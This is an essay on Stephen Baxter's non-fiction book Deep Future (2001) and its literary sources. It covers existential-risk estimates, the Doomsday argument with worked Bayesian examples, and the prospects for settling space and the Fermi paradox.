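# Stephen Baxter's Deep Future (2001) on human survival, extinction and the end of the universe

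## The book, its sources and its reception

*Deep Future* (2001), by the British science fiction novelist Stephen Baxter, is a short non-fiction book about how long humanity might last and what it would have to do to last longer. It covers the future from the twenty-first century to a time when the stars have burned out. Gollancz published the 215-page hardback in January 2001 at £18.00. The paperback cost £6.99, and Open Library's catalogue record, *Deep Future* (2001), dates it to 10 January 2002 and lists its subjects as the twenty-first century, cosmology and forecasts. On his website, Baxter describes the book as a portrait of the future and the destiny of mankind, "fact, not fiction". That label helps distinguish it from Eric Brown's *Deep Future* (1998), a short story, and from the collection Brown published under the same title in 2001.

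The term "deep future", as distinct from the book's title, means the span from millions of years ahead to the end of the universe. Even the start of that span is much further from us than the origin of our species, roughly 300,000 years ago. Human extinction is the end of the human species, whether or not any descendants survive it. Posthuman descendants are beings that come from humanity by evolution, engineering or design but are no longer human. A future can contain both. For example, if people gradually evolved into another species over ten million years, humans would be extinct even though every generation had left descendants. Whether humanity can last is therefore a question about both the survival of the species and the survival of its descendants, and hopeful answers about the deep future usually concern the descendants.

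In a 1999 interview with the reviewer Tanya Brown (*About the Author*, on his official website), Baxter said that optimism and pessimism are a question of timescale. Predicting extinction in five years is plainly pessimistic, while giving mankind five million years sounds optimistic unless it is compared with the life of the universe, which will last trillions of times longer, perhaps for ever. He thought the threat of global nuclear war was receding but that population, food production and water use were all heading the wrong way, and he called the next century "probably the bottleneck". If people got through it and started to reach out beyond Earth, he saw no limit.

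### What the book covers

The order of topics and the examples come from the publisher's descriptions, which are advertising, and not from the text of the book. According to the jacket copy, Baxter begins *Deep Future* with the decades up to 2100, asking how different life will be by then and whether technology can save us from ecological disaster. He then looks back at what the "abortive" Apollo and Shuttle programmes can teach anyone who still wants to leave Earth. Next he turns to settling space, first on the harsh planets and moons of the solar system and then across the Galaxy, and to who or what we might meet there. Finally, he asks what we can do to survive the end of time itself, long after the stars have spent their energy.

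A longer description of Baxter's book mentions genetically modified squid that travel in space, which also appear in his novel *Time* (1999), and the mining of black holes. A fuller version of the same copy, on a German bookseller's page, mentions a chapter on how nature will leave us behind if we fail, which the copywriter calls a cautionary tale. One second-hand dealer describes the book as a collection of essays, which may be a better guide to its form, as a set of linked pieces in rough order of date with room for some fiction-like description.

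The hardback copy describes a solar system "we must colonise" and a galaxy we must inherit in order to survive. In the paperback copy, Baxter considers the possibility that we are alone and wonders whether this gives us the right to inherit everything. The difference between a need and a right matters for the argument, because humanity might need the Galaxy to survive and have no claim to it, or, if nobody else is there, have an uncontested claim but no need of it for a very long time. Neither a need nor a right would establish that humans could take possession of it.

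### How Baxter came to write it

Baxter, born in Liverpool in 1957, took a mathematics degree at Cambridge and then a doctorate in aeronautical engineering. In the 1999 interview he said that the detail of research tended to drive him crazy, and that he preferred the bigger picture and telling people what he had found. He taught mathematics and physics, which he found stressful and badly paid, and then worked in industry for about ten years. According to the biographical entry *Baxter, Stephen 1957–*, he also applied in 1991 to fly as a guest astronaut with the Russian space agency, which turned him down, and he became a full-time writer in 1995. The only non-fiction the entry lists before *Deep Future* is a monograph on acoustics and two books on managing information technology, so this was his first non-fiction book for the general reader.

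Baxter described how the book came about in an email interview with *Vector* (2011), the critical journal of the British Science Fiction Association, conducted in late 2010. He recalled that at the talks and library events he gave after his first few novels, audiences asked him about science as much as about the books, including what he thought of global warming and going to Mars. He began to research harder so that he could give sensible answers, and then to write up parts of that research for astronomy and popular science magazines. One of his pieces from those years was an interview with the Apollo 16 astronaut Charlie Duke for *New Scientist*. The journalism led to "a couple of books", and he described *Deep Future* as a sweep through possible future histories.

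In science fiction, a "future history" is a consistent invented chronology that an author uses as the background to many stories. Baxter has written one of the longest in the field. His Xeelee Sequence, named after a race of immensely powerful aliens, runs from the Big Bang to five billion years from now. In it, humans spread through the Galaxy, lose a war that lasts most of a million years, and dwindle to a remnant on a walled-off Earth. A novelist can simply decide what happens, but a non-fiction book has to offer several histories, as the plural in Baxter's description indicates, and each must fit what physics and biology allow.

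Baxter told *Vector* that there is probably a big overlap between turning large scientific ideas into fiction and turning them into easy English, and that people cannot feel the truth of a piece of science until someone can tell a story about it. This is attractive as a theory of teaching, but it carries a risk for a book about the future, because a vivid story about mining a black hole makes the idea easier to picture without making it any more likely to work.

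The timing also suggests a close link between the book and Baxter's novels. It came out between the second and third volumes of his Manifold trilogy (1999 to 2001), in which the same characters live through different answers to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. In an essay on the trilogy's origins, in *The Works of Stephen Baxter* on his official website, he traces the first volume to an outline for an end-of-time novel that he had put aside in 1993, and to the question of what it would mean if we are alone. He found the thought of mankind growing old in a dying universe "pretty desolating". In 2000 he won a Spanish award for "All Aboard for the Eschaton: Science Fiction and the End of the Universe". The last part of *Deep Future*, then, took up material that he had been working on for most of a decade. The novels had not given him a conclusion, and according to The Encyclopedia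 of Science Fiction's *Baxter, Stephen*, his fiction often ends without any final answer that humans could understand.

### Clarke, Wells and Stapledon

The closest precedent for the book is *Profiles of the Future* (1962) by Arthur C. Clarke, the British writer best known for *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Both books are collections of essays by novelists with technical training. Clarke begins with experts who wrongly declared things impossible because they lacked nerve or imagination, then covers transport, communications, space travel and artificial minds. In the last chapter he describes an immensely long age after the bright stars have gone, when only dim red ones remain. He supposes that whoever lives then will have time to attempt everything, but may still envy us for having known the universe when it was young.

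Baxter met Clarke in 1992, and their first joint novel, *The Light of Other Days*, appeared in 2000, a few months before *Deep Future*. In a tribute written after Clarke's death in 2008, Baxter said that Clarke's non-fiction had been just as influential as his fiction, citing the astronomer Carl Sagan, who credited Clarke's descriptions of interplanetary flight with drawing him into space science. Elizabeth O'Reilly's *Stephen Baxter*, written for the British Council in 2010, notes that people often regard Baxter as Clarke's successor. One thing Baxter took from Clarke was his tone. Baxter places Clarke in a wartime generation of writers who mapped the future in "generally progressive and optimistic" terms. He reads one of Clarke's novels, about a farm boy who becomes a radar engineer, as a small version of the story of mankind, which must one day leave Earth as part of growing up.

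H. G. Wells gave Baxter a darker idea, that evolution has no goal and does not guarantee humanity's survival. Baxter wrote the authorised sequel to *The Time Machine* (1895), and he regards the original as one of the first great Darwinian novels, one that made its readers feel the bleak grandeur of evolution. Wells's traveller finds that humanity has split into two degenerate species, then travels further into the future to a beach under a dying sun, where there are no people.

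In a 2008 talk to the H. G. Wells Society, Baxter traced the idea to a less famous story, "The Grisly Folk" (1921), in which early humans exterminate the Neanderthals because both want the same caves, flints and game. He concluded that Wells, who longed for an end to war among humans, seems to have thought peace between competing species impossible. If Wells was right, the posthuman descendants some people hope for might wipe us out. Baxter did not endorse the view, and spoke of a "dismaying contradiction" in Wells.

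Olaf Stapledon, a British philosopher who turned to fiction, devoted a whole book to posthuman descendants. His *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen successive human species over some two billion years. In an essay about stories of solar disaster, Baxter picks out the episode in which the Eighth Men have to move to Neptune because a collision with an interstellar cloud has made the Sun flare. Although the species and the planet change, the reader can still follow a single continuous history, and talk of "our" survival in the deep future usually assumes that continuity.

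On 27 January 2001, in the month *Deep Future* came out, Clarke sent Baxter part of a letter that Stapledon had written to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane in 1945. Stapledon argued in it that a final utopia must somehow redeem the suffering of the past, or it would be less than a utopia. The letter came too late for the book, but it led Baxter to ask what could motivate a civilisation that had everything and could do anything. He built the novel *Transcendent* (2005) around that question.

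These influences do not fit together easily. Clarke treats the move into space as a promise, while in Wells nothing guarantees humanity a future. The publisher's copy for *Deep Future* has a little of each: the far future is our "only possible refuge", and nature will carry on without us if we fail to reach it.

### Reception

The book had a quiet reception, mostly inside the science fiction world. Stuart Carter reviewed it in *Vector 217*, the May/June issue (Cullen, Butler and Jeffery, 2001), and Gary K. Wolfe (2001) reviewed it in the September issue of *Locus*, the American science fiction trade magazine. Baxter had named Wolfe when asked in 1999 for his favourite critic, and added that Wolfe did not always give him rave reviews.

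Readers who rated the book mostly liked it. The reading site Margins, on its book page for Baxter, shows an average Goodreads rating of 3.91 out of 5 from 113 ratings, 72 per cent of them four or five stars and 6 per cent one or two. The figures are undated, and the page wrongly dates the book to 1985. The sample is also small and probably skewed towards Baxter's fans, because people who seek out a novelist's obscure non-fiction tend to like the novelist already.

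Author Wars, a bibliographic database, lists two nominations for *Deep Future*, one for the Hugo for best related book and one in the *Locus* poll for best non-fiction, but gives no year or placing for either. Databases of this kind sometimes use "nomination" for any work that received votes, so the entries are weak evidence that the book reached the final Hugo ballot or finished high in the *Locus* poll. Another of Baxter's books, *Omegatropic*, won the British Science Fiction Association's award for non-fiction. The association itself had published the book, a mixture of fiction and reflections on science and science fiction, in June 2001.

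Later critics have paid little attention to *Deep Future*. *Vector* gave most of its Winter 2011 issue to Baxter, with essays on the Xeelee stories, the NASA novels and the historical fiction, but its introduction mentions the book only in a list of his other non-fiction. O'Reilly's essay for the British Council does not discuss it. The lack of an American edition may have contributed. The bibliography in *Baxter, Stephen 1957–* lists a New York publisher for most of his novels of the period but only a London one for *Deep Future*.

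## Extinction and the Doomsday argument

The publisher's copy for *Deep Future*, as printed by the bookseller QBD, explicitly mentions only one danger, ecological disaster. The copy at World of Books mentions a chapter on nature after humanity. That chapter concerns the aftermath of extinction rather than its cause, but it does rule out some causes, because nature can carry on only after a disaster that spares most of the biosphere.

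### Longer lists of dangers

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, listed more than twenty threats to human survival in *The End of the World* (1996). Ronald Bracewell's review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), reproduces the list, which starts with seven familiar risks: nuclear, biological and chemical war, ozone loss, the greenhouse effect, pollution and disease. Leslie then adds natural disasters such as asteroids and nearby supernovae, and man-made ones such as runaway nanotechnology, computers that replace us and an unwillingness to rear children. He also includes bad philosophy. In *The end is nigh* (1996), an article published a month before the book, Leslie complained that many philosophers see no tragedy in the extinction of all intelligent life.

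Leslie was seriously concerned about ecological collapse. He worried that ozone loss would kill the ocean's plankton and that warming would release methane, which would cause more warming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave ecological collapse much less weight. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He ranked the sudden disasters roughly by how likely they were to cause extinction, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, an engineered disease fifth and runaway warming last of eleven. He left loss of biodiversity and air pollution off the list because he thought them too unlikely to wipe us out, and treated ecological destruction mainly as something that might stop a ruined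 civilisation from recovering.

Bostrom also warned of a "good-story bias", in which people find a scenario plausible partly because they have encountered it in films and novels. Few storytellers write about sudden extinction with no heroes and no successors. The warning is quite relevant to *Deep Future* because Baxter is a novelist.

The astronomer Martin Rees put more weight on small groups and individuals. According to Anthony Campbell's review (2003), Rees argues in *Our Final Century* (2003) that thousands or even millions of people may soon be able to make biological or chemical weapons, and that a single member of a death-seeking cult might use them. Rees gave "our present civilization on Earth" a 50 per cent chance of surviving, in a sentence quoted in *End of the world?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology. He is often quoted as giving those odds to humanity, as in the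 publisher's description in a library record for the American edition, *Our Final Hour* (2003), but a civilisation can collapse without the species dying out.

Other estimates are just as hard to compare. Leslie's article put the risk of extinction within five centuries at 40 per cent, while his book, according to Bracewell, gave a chance of survival "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the risk of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but gave no date. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects two newer figures. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a risk of one in six, with more than half of that risk coming from artificial intelligence. Ord's figure, like Bostrom's, includes catastrophes that leave survivors. All of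 these are informed guesses. Bracewell, an electrical engineer, objected that Leslie discussed the risks one by one and then reported what he felt inclined to believe, whereas an actuary would have combined them year by year.

Leslie's 40 per cent risk of extinction over five centuries, spread evenly, is about 10 per cent a century. A species that ran that risk in every century would have about one chance in 27,000 of lasting 10,000 years, a short time on the scale of the deep future. Anyone who hopes humanity will last millions of years therefore has to believe that the danger will fall steeply after the present period. Baxter's hope for a future without limit depends on such a fall, which is why his remark that the next century is "probably the bottleneck" matters so much to his case. The Doomsday argument directly challenges that hope.

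### The Carter catastrophe in *Time*

The publisher's descriptions of *Deep Future* do not mention the Doomsday argument. Baxter's best-documented use of it is in his novel *Time* (1999), published seventeen months before *Deep Future*. The novel opens with a speech by Reid Malenfant, a rocket entrepreneur, who tells his audience that humanity could be extinct in a hundred years or on its way to populating the Galaxy. Cornelius Taine, a mathematician who works for a group named Eschatology, Inc., then tries to persuade him that the second future is impossible.

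In the key scene of *Time*, Taine gives Malenfant a sealed box that holds either ten balls or a thousand. One ball has Malenfant's name on it, and a lever releases the balls in random order. His comes out third, and he says at once that the box must hold ten. Taine agrees and puts the probability at two-thirds, which is a mistake by either Taine or Baxter. If the two sizes were equally likely at the start, the probability is 99 per cent, because the named ball had a one in ten chance of coming third from a box of ten and a one in a thousand chance from a box of a thousand.

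Taine next draws three curves of human population. In one it grows without limit as people leave Earth, in another it levels off, and in the third it crashes. He argues that a person is likely to find himself alive now only if the population crashes, since in the other two cases nearly everybody is born later. He expects the end in 150 to 240 years, a range he never derives, and calls it the Carter catastrophe, after the cosmologist Brandon Carter.

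According to Fourmilab's review of the novel, the public's reactions to the prediction include apathy, hedonism, suicide cults and wars to settle old scores while there is still time. Malenfant looks for messages from the future and finds a gateway through which he sees human descendants surviving until the universe has run down. Those descendants judge that even the best possible future was not good enough, and they help a group of gifted children to set off a collapse of the vacuum at about the time Taine predicted. The collapse spreads at close to the speed of light. Leslie and Bostrom both list this danger, which is one of the very few that could destroy a civilisation spread over many stars. Baxter said in his 1999 interview on his official website that humanity in *Time* sacrifices itself to make the universe a better home for "our metaphorical children".

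The prophecy in the novel comes true because someone arranges it, not because of the statistics. The critic David Langford, reviewing *Time* on his site Ansible, called the statistical argument the point where the science felt "dodgiest". He reported that he had asked Baxter about it and was relieved to learn that Baxter did not take it seriously.

### The argument, premise by premise

Many other people have taken the Doomsday argument seriously. Carter presented it in London in the early 1980s but, according to Leslie, kept fairly quiet about it. Leslie became its main advocate. The argument needs three premises and a rule for combining them.

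1. You know roughly where you come in the order of all human births. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) puts the rank of people alive today at about 50 billion, depending on which prehistoric people count as human. Other estimates exceed 100 billion.
2. You should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, here all the humans who will ever be born. If that total is N, your chance of having any particular rank from 1 to N is 1/N.
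3. Before you consider your rank, the ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and so on gives you some starting probability for each possible value of N.

Bayes' rule then gives the new probabilities. You multiply the starting probability of each total by the chance of having your rank if that total is correct, then rescale the results to add up to one.

Suppose there are just two possibilities, 200 billion humans ever or 200 trillion, and you give the smaller total a probability of only 1 per cent. A rank of 100 billion fits both. The chance of having it is a thousand times greater under the smaller total, so:

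P(200 billion | rank) = (0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.91

The risk has risen from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. At about 130 million births a year, humanity would reach the smaller total in under 800 years. Reaching the larger one would take about 1.5 million years, so it would not require anyone to leave Earth.

This shift depends only on the ratio of the two totals, not on any fact about bombs or viruses, which is why the argument's supporters think it should worry even people who find the ordinary evidence reassuring. Leslie used the argument cautiously, raising a 5 per cent risk over five centuries to 40 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 13. Yet he also wrote that one human in ten would have lived when we did if we die out soon, but perhaps only one in 10,000, or fewer than one in ten million, in a long future. Those ratios would multiply the odds by a thousand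 to a million.

A concession Leslie made about chance may explain his caution. In *Time*, Malenfant's former wife, Emma Stoney, objects that the box holds a fixed number of balls, while the number of future humans is still undecided. Taine tells her that she is right to be sceptical, then changes the subject to thirty years of research. Leslie gave a better answer in *Risking human extinction* (1999). He accepted that the world is probably indeterministic and that the argument must be weakened to allow for it, but held that even the weaker form should make us more reluctant to expect a long future. If what people are like and what they have built have already nearly settled the outcome, then the total number of humans is nearly fixed, even if nobody knows it, and the argument can be applied to it.

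### Are we a random sample?

Most critics attack the second premise. Nobody picked you at random from a container of all past and future people, as Taine's lever picks balls. Mark Greenberg, reviewing Leslie in the London Review of Books (*Apocalypse not just now*), called the argument a case of "probabilistic illusion" that rests on hidden assumptions and imprecise analogies. Langford made the related point, in an aside, that any history containing humanity, however long, must have somebody living in its early part.

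Leslie replies that someone has to come first, but that it would be rash to assume it is you. He imagines 100,000 technological civilisations. If everyone in them believed their own civilisation was the earliest, only about one in 100,000 would be right. The same defence works against the objection that an ancient Roman could have used the argument and been wrong. Those who live early will be misled, but if everybody who ever lives uses the argument, most of them will be right.

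The dispute is over what we have observed. That somebody has rank 100 billion is certain under both totals in the example, so it favours neither, but that *I* have that rank is much more probable under the smaller one. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, the most recent treatment of any weight, includes the rank among the details that define the observer instead of counting it as separate information, and finds that it is then only "slightly informative" about the total. According to Campbell, Rees was not entirely convinced by the Doomsday argument but admitted that it is hard to explain what is wrong with it.

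### Gott's version

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, independently arrived at the argument and in 1993 published a version that needs no starting probabilities. If we are observing humanity at a random moment in its lifetime, there is a 95 per cent chance that the moment falls after the first fortieth of that lifetime and before the last fortieth. The future would be 39 times as long as the past if one fortieth had passed, and 1/39 as long if one fortieth remained. For a species 200,000 years old, the age Gott used, this gives a 95 per cent chance of lasting between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

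If humans have existed for 600,000 years, Gott's rule gives a 2.5 per cent chance that they will die out within the next 15,000 years, which is the lower limit of his range. A review in Books in Canada starts from the same age but wrongly reports a 95 per cent chance that humans will survive no more than 15,000 years longer.

Gott said that he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and calculated a 50 per cent chance that it would last between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It fell after 20. The method works reasonably well when we know only how old something is, but badly when we know more. For example, it would give a 100-year-old woman a 95 per cent chance of living between 2.6 and 3,900 more years, although we know that people don't live nearly as long as the upper figure.

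The result also depends on what one counts. If you take a random human birth instead of a random year, and there have been 100 billion births so far, the range is from 2.6 billion to 3.9 trillion more births. At today's birth rate, those would take between 20 years and 30,000 years. Counting births instead of years lowers the upper limit from millions of years to thousands, although the facts about humanity are the same.

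### Who belongs in the reference class?

So far "human" has meant *Homo sapiens*, but the mathematics does not require this. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* points out that one person can run two overlapping analyses, one for *Homo sapiens* and one for the whole genus *Homo*. If the genus is 2.5 million years old, Gott's rule gives it between about 64,000 and 97.5 million more years. The two results do not conflict, since our species could end while another species of *Homo* continued. The argument forecasts the end of whichever class one chooses. In an extreme case, one could choose the class of people who have heard of the Doomsday argument. That class is only a few decades old, so the argument implies that it may soon be empty, perhaps through loss of interest in the argument.

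It is hard to decide whether to count posthuman descendants in the Doomsday argument. If they count, our early position is evidence that the whole line will end soon. If they do not, it is evidence only that there will soon be no more humans, which would also be true if our grandchildren turned themselves into something else. In Campbell's summary of Rees, the human race is unlikely to last much longer "at least in its present form", which allows for this possibility. Extinction in this narrow sense is compatible with the most hopeful futures in *Deep Future*.

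Bostrom accepted that the argument may be sound in theory but thought it was a mistake to apply it to our case, because some of its conditions do not hold. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), he attributed the problem largely to the reference class. We have no agreed rule for choosing one, and people can reasonably choose either a class in which the argument fails or one in which it works, so the reference class problem does not refute the argument.

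### The self-indication assumption

Another reply keeps the same reference class but adjusts the probabilities before taking your birth rank into account. It uses the self-indication assumption, which holds that your existence is evidence that many observers exist, because a world with more people has more chances to include you. You would therefore multiply the starting probability of each possible total number of people by that total.

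In the example, the larger total contains a thousand times as many people, so the odds in its favor are multiplied by a thousand. Taking account of your birth rank then multiplies the odds in favor of the smaller total by a thousand, which exactly cancels the first change.

| | 200 billion humans | 200 trillion humans |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1% | 99% |
| Using birth rank only | 91% | 9% |
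| Using self-indication only | 0.001% | 99.999% |
| Using both | 1% | 99% |

The two factors cancel whatever numbers are chosen, because one is N and the other is 1/N. The probabilities therefore return to their original values, and we are left with the usual evidence about ordinary dangers.

Bostrom objects to this with a story about a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two, which are equally well supported. On one, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the other, a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely, simply because we exist. The self-indication assumption implies that the philosopher knows this, though most people feel that he cannot. Knowing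 our birth rank would cancel the effect, but nobody knows our rank among all the observers in the universe.

Rejecting the assumption has an equally strange consequence, as another of Bostrom's stories shows. Adam and Eve know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants, and that otherwise they will be the only two people ever to live. By the reasoning of the Doomsday argument, it would be extraordinary to be the first two of billions, so they can be almost certain that Eve will not conceive, whatever they do. This conclusion is presumptuous too, and it concerns an ordinary biological event that we understand well. The story seems at least as good a reason to distrust the Doomsday argument as the story of the philosopher is to distrust the reply to it.

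### Why settling the Galaxy is no escape

When Malenfant hears that the end is two centuries away, he thinks people could use that time to spread across the solar system, so that no single disaster would kill them all. Taine tells him it will not help. Taine's argument does not depend on any particular threat or on where people live.

Taine could have gone further, because settlement makes the arithmetic worse. If the 200 trillion in the example becomes 200 billion billion, a modest figure for a settled galaxy, the ratio between the two totals rises to a billion. A 1 per cent starting probability of early extinction then becomes odds of about ten million to one in favour. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010), Leslie gives a milder version, in which perhaps one human in 100,000 would have lived as early as you if the species fills its galaxy.

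Settling other worlds would not cause the extinction, and it would protect people against asteroids, plagues and wars on one planet. The starting probabilities should include that protection. But it could outweigh a factor of a billion only if the risk of dying out before we spread were below about one in a billion, and none of the estimates above is nearly that low. On this reasoning, the better the future that settlement could bring, the more surprising it is that we live before it.

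Under the self-indication assumption, the size of the potential future population makes no difference, because the extra factor of a billion appears on both sides and cancels. If the settlers would no longer be human, they would fall outside the reference class, and our birth rank would be no evidence about them.

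## Settling space and the descendants who might do it

Apart from the Doomsday argument, Baxter's case for leaving Earth faces more practical doubts, starting with how little of the journey people have made. The hardback copy calls Apollo and the Shuttle "abortive", which seems harsh for Apollo, since it landed twelve people on the Moon, but fair for what followed. Nobody has landed there since 1972, and the Shuttle never left low Earth orbit.

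### A Moon base or a space station

Baxter was eleven when Apollo 11 landed, and he expected bases on Mars by 1980, as NASA was then proposing. In the 1999 interview on his official website, he said NASA had played down the wonder of the Moon to make the risk look smaller, which he called a "big mistake". He was harsher about the International Space Station, then under construction, calling it "an orbiting white elephant" that would use up billions and yield nothing that could not have been learned on the cheaper Russian station Mir. NASA had reached the Moon without a station, and when its budget came under threat, the proposed cuts were to good uncrewed science.

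Baxter wanted to scrap the International Space Station and spend the money on a crewed Moon base and a fleet of robot probes to more distant places. The Moon is only three days away, and people could learn to live off local materials there, especially if it has water. He was partly right to dismiss the station, since the longest single spaceflight, 437 days, took place on Mir. But anyone who hopes to settle space needs to know how living there affects many different people, and the station has supplied much of that evidence.

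Baxter later softened his view of NASA. Soon after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, he told James Palmer of the magazine *Strange Horizons* that it was not the agency's fault that astronauts had stopped exploring. He also praised its robot missions and the experience gained with the Shuttle.

NASA's current plan is close to what Baxter wanted in 1999. The agency has sidelined Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit, in favour of a base on the surface (Sauers, *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*, 2026). But progress is slow. Artemis II was a flyby of the Moon, and Artemis III will take four astronauts only to low Earth orbit, in 2027, to test systems for later landings (NASA, 2026). The agency hopes to land a crew in 2028 and, according to ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026), to have people permanently on the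 Moon by 2032.

### Asteroids, Mars and the bill

Baxter gave Palmer a reason for going into space other than escaping a catastrophe. If energy generation and mining moved off Earth, he said, civilisation could keep growing while the planet did what it is good at, "hosting the only biosphere we know of". This would help with ecological disaster, the one danger the publisher's copy names, and would not require a self-sufficient colony.

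His character Malenfant goes much further. In a speech in Random House's published extract from the Manifold novels, he proposes probes that spread from star to star, with each generation paying for the next. Earth would pay only for the first few, at less than the real cost of Apollo. He credits the general vision to the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard, who in 1918 imagined our descendants leaving a dying Sun in arks built from asteroids.

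In *Cosmic escapism*, a review of another book about colonising the Galaxy, the geophysicist Ivan Tolstoy and the philosopher Mary Midgley argued that no planet could afford it. They called the idea an "obsolete future" that the cold war had kept going. Malenfant would answer that no planet has to, because the machines copy themselves. But nobody has built a machine that can turn raw rock into a complete copy of itself, computer chips included, so he reaches his low price by assuming that somebody has already solved the hardest problem. Investors on Earth would also get nothing back from a mine ten light years away.

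Visiting Mars would be a far smaller task than remaking it. From 2004 Baxter worked for over two years on a British Interplanetary Society design for a base at the Martian north pole, which he describes in an article on his official website. The team planned to house ten astronauts in inflatable modules, raised on stilts above the carbon dioxide that freezes out of the air each winter. They concluded that with foreseeable equipment the crew could drill only a few hundred metres into the ice cap, which is three kilometres deep. Baxter admitted that by 2037, when the imagined mission would begin, robots might be clever enough to make the crew unnecessary.

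Terraforming means altering a planet until people can live on it without domes. Mars has less than 1 per cent of Earth's air pressure, and in 2018 the planetary scientists Bruce Jakosky and Christopher Edwards estimated that releasing all the readily accessible carbon dioxide there would raise this to only about 2 per cent. In another article, Baxter suggests importing nitrogen from Saturn's moon Titan. Matching Earth's nitrogen pressure on Mars would take about three billion billion kilograms, a third of Titan's atmosphere, or three billion shiploads of a million tonnes each. This is physically possible, but terraforming would take too long to protect people from a danger expected this century.

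### Would more worlds prevent extinction?

World of Books' description of the book treats settling space as a condition of survival. How much it would protect people depends on the danger. An asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption or runaway warming would affect only one planet, but a hostile artificial intelligence, a long war or a general unwillingness to have children could affect every settled world. Distance helps against some dangers. A ship could carry an engineered disease to Mars in months, but the disease would probably die out on a voyage of a thousand years. Distance would only delay a collapse of the vacuum for people in its path.

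Suppose that each world has a 9 per cent chance per century of a disaster confined to it, and that there is a 1 per cent chance per century of a disaster that would destroy every world. The total risk for one planet is then roughly the 10 per cent per century implied by Leslie's estimate. The split between the two risks is invented for this example, which also assumes that local disasters are independent and that survivors on other worlds resettle a dead one within a century.

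| Self-sufficient worlds | Risk of extinction per century | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 1 in 34,000 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 16% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 34% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 37% |

Settling a second world greatly reduces the risk of extinction. A third still helps, but the next seven add almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from disasters that would threaten every world. Settlement can therefore get humanity past local disasters, but surviving for millions of years would still require the shared risk to fall almost to zero.

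Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks settlement would increase the shared risk. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he argues that space technology has already increased the danger of nuclear war, because long-range missiles travel through space. The means to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Colonies with different interests, and eventually different biology, would have reasons to fight and no common government to stop them. In the example, if ten worlds raised the shared risk from 1 to 2 per cent, the chance of lasting 10,000 years would fall to 13 per cent, lower than the chance for two worlds at the old level of risk.

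Deudney's argument is strongest within the solar system, where rivals can reach each other in months or years. It is weaker between stars, since an attacker would wait centuries for a result. But people would have to settle the solar system, where the danger is greater, before they could settle other stars.

### When could a colony do without Earth?

Only a self-sufficient world counts in the table. A Mars base that imports medicines and microchips would die soon after Earth did. Jean-Marc Salotti, an engineer at Bordeaux, calculated in 2020 that a self-sufficient Mars settlement would need 110 people, living simply and sharing nearly everything. He compared the working hours they would have with the hours that essential tasks would take. Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, talks of a million people in an industrial city. A colony meant to outlast Earth would need to keep replacing its most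 complicated equipment indefinitely, so the true figure is probably much closer to Musk's.

Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in Martian gravity, which is 38 per cent of Earth's. In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith give this as one reason to wait. They don't oppose settlement in principle, but they would do decades of research first and then send a large group. Shelters on Earth would protect against many of the same disasters at far lower cost. Even after the impact that killed the dinosaurs, Earth had breathable air and liquid water, which Mars lacks.

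The science writer Henry Gee argues that to avoid extinction, people must learn to live in space within the next century or two, while there are still enough of them to invent what they need. Technology would let them live there, as it once let them spread into every climate on Earth. According to theartsdesk's *Henry Gee*, a review of his book *The Decline and Fall of the Human Empire*, he expects world population to peak around the middle of this century and perhaps fall below a billion by 2300. The survivors would form isolated groups with little genetic variety, which would die out one by one over a few thousand years.

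The reviewer at theartsdesk doubted the deadline, because a world of fewer than a billion people, with much poorer communications, produced Galileo, Newton and Darwin. He added that humans are, as far as we know, the first species to understand what usually happens to species, and that many other technologies might change our prospects. The early space colonies that Gee's remedy requires would also be small, isolated groups with little genetic variety, which is what he fears on Earth. And if people on Earth don't want children, settlers in cramped habitats may not want them either.

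### The Fermi paradox

If settling other stars is possible, someone else should already have done it. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, and simple arithmetic makes the question hard to dismiss.

Suppose settlers travel 10 light years at 1 per cent of the speed of light, which takes 1,000 years. They then spend another 1,000 years building up an industry before sending out more ships, so the frontier moves 10 light years every 2,000 years. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so crossing it takes 10,000 hops, or 20 million years. The Galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, long enough for settlers to have crossed it 500 times.

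Changing the speed does not remove the problem. Malenfant allows ten to a hundred million years for his probes. Even at the speed of Voyager 1, at which Alpha Centauri is 73,000 years away, the crossing would take about 1.7 billion years. The weak point is the assumption that a ship and its society could keep working for 170,000 years between stops.

The astronomer Michael Hart concluded in 1975 that no other civilisation exists in the Galaxy, since none has come here. Robert Gray thinks this argument is wrongly attributed to Fermi. *The Fermi Question* (Centauri Dreams, 2015) recounts that Fermi published nothing on the subject, and that the term "Fermi paradox" did not appear in print until 27 years after the lunch at which he raised the question. Gray believes Fermi doubted that interstellar travel was feasible, not that aliens existed. If Fermi's doubt was correct, it would explain why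 no aliens have come here, but humans would probably be confined to the solar system too.

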